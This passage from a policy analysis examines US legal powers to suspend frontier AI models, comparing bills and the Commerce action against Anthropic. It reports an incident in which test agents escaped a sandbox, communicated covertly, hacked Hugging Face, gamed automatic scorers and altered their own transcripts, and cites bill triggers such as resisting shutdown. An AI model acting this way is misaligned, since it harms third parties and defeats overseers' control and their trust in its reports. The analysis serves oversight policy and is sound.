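The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Read strictly, the action against Anthropic does not contradict this promise, because the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises and Lutnick relied on export law. The Center for American Progress nevertheless sees the action as a stark contradiction. Just Security argued that the President could not have created compulsory licensing by executive order anyway, unless he invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one. The export-control letter invoked an existing statute, but it is far from certain that the statute authorises compulsory licensing.

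In practice, the two instruments soon began to operate together. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration reportedly gave OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. Lutnick similarly wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

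Critics from different political camps say this amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the scheme "de facto involuntary licensing". The critics' best evidence is Kessler's answer when asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

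The scheme is voluntary in law, but a large developer would take a considerable risk by refusing. OpenAI broke no law by asking to launch sooner, and would have broken none by launching without permission. But it waited about 12 days, having watched its main rival lose two products overnight, and a company's lawyers would surely advise it to take Kessler's remark seriously. Companies have other reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts and a wish to avoid helping criminals, and two models in one summer do not prove that every developer must wait for approval.

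### The unpublished review framework

Around 1 August, the administration finished the framework that the executive order required, but did not publish it. Some material is bound to be secret, since publishing a benchmark of hacking ability would show attackers what to look for. But describing who takes part, what they agree to and what happens if they refuse would reveal much less. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

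Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The organisation's reasons, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, are that officials are choosing which companies may release products and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress, and that this administration has a history of rewarding friendly companies and punishing others.

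The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. In an interview on 2 September, Lutnick said the administration now trusted the company. "They've done what we asked" and "They're back on the right side", he said, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He may have meant only that Anthropic had improved its security. But a developer looking to his remarks for how to avoid a similar order would conclude that cooperation matters at least as much as any technical standard.

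The parties to the lawsuit reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a little-known website, summarises the government's letter and its index of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government says disclosing the withheld information could gravely damage national security, and it also cites exemptions for commercial secrets, legal advice and internal deliberation. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

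Despite the refusal, the index shows that 28 of the records are messages to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. Officials therefore kept approving particular customers for months after the dispute with Anthropic ended. The record the government cites for its legal authority is a draft executive order of 24 May, which predates the final order, the letter to Anthropic and the framework.

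## Emergency orders in the bills before the US Congress

Lutnick had to use a law written for exports to stop Anthropic's models. Members of Congress have since introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to suspend a frontier model, and Anthropic has circulated a draft that would leave the decision to a judge. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of them.

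The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of the bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. Much of it resembles the state statutes, including its provisions on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict one developer's work on one model, a power the state statutes don't provide.

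### What the Secretary would have to find

The Secretary may act after finding that the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the states do, with the same thresholds (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage) and nearly the same list of causes.

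The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the only other source is another foundation model. This exclusion would therefore not have helped Anthropic in June, when it argued that rival models could do the same work as Fable. The clause on weapons might have helped it more, because that clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available".

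An "imminent catastrophic risk" means "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this definition, only the risk has to be close, and a risk can be present long before anyone is hurt. A Secretary could argue that a model able to help build a weapon presents a catastrophic risk from the day it exists. A developer would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the question without deferring to the Secretary.

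The bill's heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and spending, but Section 8 has no such test. The Secretary could suspend the model of any company that had trained one with more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it to cover a capable model trained with less. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, says in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and spares start-ups, which is true of the heavier duties but not of Section 8.

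An order may cover all of a model's uses or only some users, purposes or channels of access, and the Secretary may make it depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. The containment order would fit these terms, because the Secretary could bar the company from connecting its model to the internet for as long as it lacked a tested sandbox, but could not make the company build one. If a repair would remove the danger, the order has to describe the repair, but the company could leave the model switched off instead of making it.

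### From a provisional order to a final one

Every suspension would begin with a provisional order, because the Secretary may issue a final order only while a provisional one on the same conduct is in effect. A provisional order requires a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk but no technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time for this. In that case, the Secretary must explain in writing why waiting was impossible and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

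The order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer. It must describe the conduct that creates the risk, give the basis for the order, and state the criteria for lifting it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June included neither reasons nor such criteria.

The order also binds anyone who knows of it and joins the developer in the forbidden conduct. That would probably include a cloud company that kept hosting the model, so Commerce could achieve the same effect as the FCA does by notifying a company's bank. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order extends to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would make it harder to escape an order by distilling the model into a new one.

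For a final order, the Secretary must make the full finding and set out its factual basis and the main reasons in writing. If Commerce has published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary must apply them and attach the result. But section 8 does not oblige Commerce to publish any methods, so this requirement could never take effect. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the rest of the Act, but need not follow the advice.

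A final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that date.

Suppose that the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027 and the company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing:

- **1 March:** the provisional order takes effect.
- **11 March:** the company applies for a hearing, ten days after service.
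- **10 April:** the Secretary's deadline for ruling on the application, 30 days after receiving it.
- **15 April:** the provisional order lapses, 45 days after service, and the Secretary issues a final order the same day.
- **14 July:** the final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary has made a fresh finding and renewed it.
- **12 October:** a renewal for the full 90 days lapses.

The bill leaves it unclear whether a provisional order is still in effect on the day it lapses, so a careful Secretary would sign the final order on 14 April.

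The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, mentions only the 45-day limit. Under the bill's text, a provisional order can end sooner because it also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing. If the company applied on 3 March, the Secretary would have to rule by 2 April. A ruling that day would leave until 9 April to issue a final order, which could run no later than 8 July.

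If the Secretary failed to rule, no final order would be possible and the provisional order would lapse on 15 April. The Secretary could not replace it with another provisional order unless the facts had materially changed. In Britain, an immediate requirement would stay in force despite a similar delay.

The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once the company meets the order's criteria or the imminent risk has passed. A company can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer with written reasons. If the company applies again without new facts, the Secretary may refuse without further consideration.

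### The hearing, the courts and Congress

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard the FRONTIER Act does not define. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, conducts the hearing. The Secretary then decides whether the evidence was adequate, so the burden of proof offers less protection than it appears to.

The Secretary must give the company all the information behind the order, and Section 8 makes no exception for classified material. A Secretary with intelligence about a foreign military might therefore have to either reveal it to the company or leave it out of the case for the order.

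No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, so if the Secretary never does, an ordinary challenge can never begin. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension under section 8 could end before any judge could examine it. An exception covers claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company that thought the Secretary was punishing it for its politics might not qualify, because it would be challenging one order rather than the power to make orders.

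A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The district court must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the district court suspends it. The judge may set the order aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. This is the usual American standard, and it is narrower than the one the British Upper Tribunal applies.

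The Secretary must send Congress a copy of every order and the reasons for it within three days, and report on the use of the power every six months. The Secretary must also publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, apart from redactions. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, so for the first six weeks a few congressional committees might be the only outsiders able to read the government's reasons.

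A company that disobeys an order risks a civil penalty of $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or directs someone else to, can go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop action taken on that ground by any other means. The clause would make a repeat of the June order harder but might not prevent it. Lutnick relied on legal provisions about military intelligence and emerging technology, and Commerce could claim that a similar letter was unrelated to imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to prove the real reason for the letter, which is difficult when the letter gives no reasons.

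### How Commerce would learn of a danger

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to Commerce within 72 hours. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state statutes require death or bodily injury. If the model in the running example escaped its sandbox and got into a few outside servers, the company would have to report the incident. Anthropic's proposed definitions keep the requirement of death or injury.

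The bill puts more duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report to Commerce at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after an incident.

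If a verifier finds the precautions inadequate, it recommends fixes, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The bill does not expressly require the developer to accept the recommendations. The government could enforce the general rules on safety frameworks, but it would have no power to make a particular company fix a known weakness until catastrophe was imminent.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, asked for this gap to be filled so that the government could push companies to fix weaknesses early. Fathom has an interest in the model's success, but here it was criticising a bill built around that model.

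*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the FRONTIER Act dropped an earlier draft's protections for employees who report dangers. An employee could therefore be fired for using the bill's confidential reporting channel. Employees may well be the first to know that a sandbox leaks, so the omission could also make the emergency power less useful.

### Support for the FRONTIER Act, and the dispute over state law

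Safety advocates have mostly welcomed the bill, with reservations. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI developers, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI risk, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

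Much of the opposition has concerned a different part of the bill, section 9, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. Read literally, section 9 would still let a state create its own shutdown power, because the restricted duties do not include orders to suspend a model and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials.

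The dispute began with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the 269-page discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, were among those who attacked its limits on state law. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The draft was broader than the FRONTIER Act and would have overridden more state law, so the trade associations' support for it is weak evidence that AI companies want section 8.

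### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own bill, after Politico reported on it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

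The larger difference is that Commerce could ask for a suspension, but only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could order one. The draft would bar other departments and officials from suspending a model themselves. Independent evaluators, registered with Commerce, would examine developers periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

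Requiring a judge's order addresses the fear of favouritism better than a hearing inside Commerce does, because someone outside the government's dispute with the company decides before the model goes offline. It would also take longer, though how much longer depends on whether the judge could act before hearing from the company, as American judges can when they grant a temporary restraining order in other cases. Commerce would still have some discretion, since nobody could make it ask for an order against a company it favoured.

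The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that a company the law would regulate wrote the draft. Anthropic also had a recent reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost two products in June without a judge's involvement. Its draft would override some state laws, including California's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company had said in June that Congress should override state laws only through a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposed framework. The draft may meet that standard, which Anthropic set itself.

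Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's requirement for a judge and its shorter list of dangers both support that view.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

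Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. H.R. 9917 would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Beyond this general rule, the Secretary of Homeland Security could impose individual requirements by emergency order, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

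The trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act is an event that has already happened. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its capabilities from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer never intended, as well as unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Several of these events involve no injury or loss, so Homeland Security could act on a warning sign that Commerce might not be able to call an imminent catastrophe.

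The order must be proportionate to the incident. Officials might begin by telling the company to restrict access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, then order a full shutdown if that failed. The company would carry out the order itself and preserve the model's weights and records. Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers but could inspect its premises to check that it had complied.

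Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a large gap in the bill, which covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not cover the incident that prompted it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill might not cover the doubtful sandbox either, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers internal use.

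The financial tests could also exclude new models. A system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick acted. Unless officials treated it as the same technology as earlier Claude models, it would have had no revenue from the previous year.

Lieu argues that the federal government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Reason that the government would be very unlikely to use such a law in time to stop an intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and then stop competing on safety.

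Thierer's doubt about speed is partly right. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and an intruding agent could finish its attack before then. But officials who already know of a danger can act fast, as Commerce did in June, and an order could still prevent a second attack. His prediction that companies would do the minimum is harder to test and applies to most safety rules. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day, according to Reason, and ten times that for a company that ignored an emergency order.

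| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days provisional, then 90 days final, renewable | Hearing inside Commerce; federal courts in D.C. after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk on the same scale, from fewer causes | Federal judge in D.C., at Commerce's request | None reported by CNA | A judge decides before any suspension |
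| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident, such as resisting shutdown, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | None given by Broadband Breakfast | Company can petition Homeland Security |

### Other federal proposals

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. The News International gives no details of any power in the bill to stop a model.

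WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two more proposals. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act in September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. As described, the bill would produce guidance for organisations, not orders to a particular company. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to ban the development of "superintelligence" permanently. Their ban would be a general rule, so no official would decide which company to stop.

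### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended on 3 January. If Congress does not pass the bills by then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

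The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan support may not last. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws that protect the public less than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Lieu has said he would reject any bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, and is drafting his own on testing and auditing. Anthropic was still seeking a sponsor for its draft when it confirmed the proposal in October.

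Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. But President Trump has dismissed the AI companies' calls for regulation, and he could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, so an override would also need many Republican votes.

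## What should trigger the power

The FRONTIER Act would let an official act on a forecast of catastrophe, while the AI Kill Switch Act would make the official wait for a listed incident. Legislators could instead base the power on a company's breach of a duty, or on an official's judgement that an order would be useful. The choice of trigger largely determines how early the regulator can act and how much it has to prove.

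### Four kinds of trigger

Breach of an existing duty is the most familiar trigger. The regulator shows that a rule applied to the company and that the company broke it. Companies can read the rule in advance and a court can check the finding, so an official has little room for favouritism. The trigger fails when nobody foresaw the danger, because a company can obey every rule and still build something dangerous. The regulator also has to wait for a breach, so how early it can act depends on the duty. A duty to test a sandbox before using it permits an order before any model has been placed inside, but a duty not to injure anyone permits an order only after someone is hurt.

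With a defined-event trigger, the statute lists events, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and the regulator may act once one of them has happened, regardless of fault. Proving that an event happened is usually quicker than proving who was to blame. But the list covers only events its drafters thought of, and a company has an incentive to describe an incident as something not on the list.

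If a forecast of harm is enough to trigger the power, the regulator can act before anything has gone wrong, which matters most where the first serious accident could be very large. But forecasts are the easiest findings to dispute, and the company usually holds most of the evidence. If the law requires a high probability of harm, the order may come too late, but a low threshold could cover almost any highly capable model.

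The broadest trigger lets the regulator act when it judges that doing so would serve its objectives, as the British "desirable" ground does. The regulator has to show only that the order would advance an aim such as public safety, not that harm is likely. This covers dangers the drafters did not foresee, but it gives companies the least warning and courts the least to check.

The triggers, as listed here, tend to go from narrow and late to broad and early. But a statute that lists near misses as events may let a regulator issue an order well before any official could prove a forecast.

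### When an order is worth its cost

The earlier comparison of expected harm with cost assumed that an order would remove the danger completely. Most orders remove only part of it. Let *p* be the chance of harm without the order, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, *r* the share of that loss the order averts, and *C* the cost of the order. The order is worth making when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*).

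Suppose, with invented figures, that the loss would be $1 billion and the order would avert half of it. An order costing $20 million is worth making if the chance of harm is above 4%, because $20 million is 4% of $500 million. An order costing $90 million is worth making if the chance is above 18%. Under this rule, the probability a regulator needs rises with the cost of the order, so there is no single standard of proof.

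The rule treats every loss as a sum of money, although some losses, such as deaths, can't be reversed the way a company can resume sales after a mistaken order. A crude correction is to give irreversible losses extra weight, like the double weight for bystanders in the earlier comparison. Without some limit, a large enough predicted loss would then justify any order, even if the loss was very unlikely. A statute therefore also needs a minimum standard of evidence that applies however severe the predicted harm.

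A different problem is that the company knows more than the regulator about both the danger and the cost of delay, and it gains by understating the danger and overstating the cost. A regulator that relies on the company's estimates of both will act too rarely. It could require the company to show how it reached them and assume the worse case if the company refuses, much as the FCA treated Beauforce's missing records as a reason to act.

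Repeated false alarms also carry a cost that no single calculation includes. Imagine that one model in 100 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3%.

If every dangerous model would cause the $1 billion loss, the flag justifies the $20 million order but not the $90 million one. But eleven of every twelve flagged models would be safe, and after a run of mistaken orders, companies might stop cooperating and legislators might take the power away. If a second, equally accurate test also flagged the model, the probability that it is dangerous would rise to 45%, enough to justify the $90 million order. That holds only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, and tests built on the same method probably would not.

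### The Hugging Face incident

The running example of a doubtful sandbox has a close real counterpart. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. OpenAI dates the main events as follows in its technical report:

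- **26 May:** during training, agents exploit a flaw in an internal server that supplies them with software, and reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices forbidden internet access and sees an agent using the server as a message board.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run, in which agents have gained administrator access to the server. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
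- **5 July:** after the server fails, responders discover the administrator-level break-in and take the server offline.
- **7 July:** the cyber tests resume, with some weaknesses repaired.
- **8 July:** agents reach the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** agents break into Hugging Face, run their own code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents with an intrusion that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

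At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

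OpenAI says the agents chose Hugging Face because they were looking for the solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. This matters for a forecast because a company could remove the first motive by hiding the answers better, but the second only by changing how it tests or trains its models.

### Which trigger would have allowed an order

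The breach route has been slow. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and wants a judge to order the company to change how it works. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

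A group of states had moved faster in August, sending a letter that demanded that OpenAI halt this kind of testing until it could show the testing was under control (Reuters, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). But such a letter does not bind a company the way an order does, and OpenAI had already stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July. A specific duty to keep models under test off the internet would have changed the timing, because OpenAI would have broken it on 26 May, and its own team's observations would have been the evidence.

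California's list of reportable events did not help either. A deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had been less certain in July. Only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply without actual harm. They thought the deception was arguable and the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to establish.

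The later evidence on deception is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had studied how to falsify their own records and had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says the agents were trying to fool automatic graders and showed little sign of wanting to mislead human reviewers. A court could rule either way on whether fooling a grader counts as subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the statute (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

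A broader list would have caught the earlier escapes. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed in October that developers report failures of critical safeguards and loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The deadline for such a report would then have mattered a great deal. Besides the ordinary limits of 72 hours and 15 days in the state statutes, California gives developers 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent threat, as a California Assembly analysis of SB 53 explains. If each discovery had started the clock, these reports would have been due before or after the attack of 11 July as follows:

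| What OpenAI knew | Due in 24 hours | Due in 72 hours | Due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Break-in to the server, 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |

Even a timely report might not have led to an order. OpenAI admits that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the message board mattered, so their report might have described only a hacked server that the company had already repaired.

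By 5 July, a forecast of another escape could have supported an order, though a forecast of catastrophe would have been much harder to support. Agents had got past the controls in May and again in June, through the same server, and the company was about to restart similar tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that suspending the tests for two weeks would have cost $2 million, that a break-in would have cost outsiders $20 million, and that the suspension would have averted 80% of that loss. The order would then have been justified if the chance of a break-in was above 12.5%, which would have been easy to defend after two escapes in six weeks.

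With a trigger based on its objectives, a regulator could lawfully have acted in May, but it would still have needed to know what OpenAI's internal team knew. If it had known everything, it would have had many occasions to act. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and most may have been minor. If one in 80 led to an attack as costly as the invented one, a single loss of control would imply a 1.25% probability of such an attack and justify an order costing no more than $200,000. That might pay for extra monitoring, but not for a suspension. Repeated escapes from one sandbox by similar agents are much stronger evidence than one average loss of control, but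 a trigger that rests on an official's judgement does not require the official to take that difference into account.

### Thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion

A regulator can meet such a threshold before the harm occurs, at least in law, if the statute applies it to the size of a foreseeable harm, as the FRONTIER Act does. This is impossible if the statute counts people already killed or injured, as part of the state definition of an incident does.

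In practice the regulator would have to show that the model could do that much damage, that it would try or somebody would use it to try, and that the safeguards would fail. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence of failing safeguards and fair evidence of ability, since agents able to enter one company's network could probably enter others. It is much weaker evidence of what the agents would be willing to do. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. But their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which the regulator would need to know to forecast 50 casualties.

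One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one, but stressed that this was a personal opinion. An official could reasonably give that opinion weight because the investigator had read the transcripts. The company would object that it is not a finding, and a court might agree.

A size threshold is also based on only one of the four quantities in the decision rule. A remote chance of losing $1.1 billion might meet it, while an even chance of losing $900 million would not. The defence of such a threshold is that it limits discretion by reserving the power for the gravest cases. That makes sense for an order that takes a major product away from everyone, but less sense for suspending one test or asking for a report. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that light reporting duties should cover a wide range of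 incidents and heavier duties a narrow range. They add that a report is meant to establish how serious an incident was, so the law should not require the company to know this before it reports. California's emergency office replies that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair objection to requiring reports of everything, but a statute could cover escapes from a sandbox without covering every stolen password.

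### Where the evidence comes from

Companies' own incident reports contain details that nobody else has, at least at first. OpenAI's account is most believable where it embarrasses the company, as when OpenAI admits that staff let the June run continue. Its reassuring claims deserve less weight. OpenAI says its own experiments after the incident showed that the instructions and software around its commercial products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but Wijk and colleagues did not check this because the company's safeguards were outside their remit. The reports that state law requires are much thinner than OpenAI's voluntary one, and Arnold and Llerena describe them as little more than a date and a brief summary. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, so outsiders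 cannot easily correct a misleading one.

Victims can report incidents sooner than developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. California's system for reporting critical safety incidents is open to the public as well as developers, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, so a victim could use it. A victim has no reason to protect the developer, but it may not know who attacked it.

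Outside evaluators are more independent than the company, but they still depend on it for access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and had about 1,300 after later visits. The additional transcripts changed their understanding considerably. Many transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing these limits makes the report more trustworthy, but the limits show why a regulator should be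 able to appoint evaluators itself.

METR says a thorough investigation of why a model misbehaved could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner (The Decoder). Outside evaluators are therefore better at confirming or correcting an urgent order than at providing the grounds for it.

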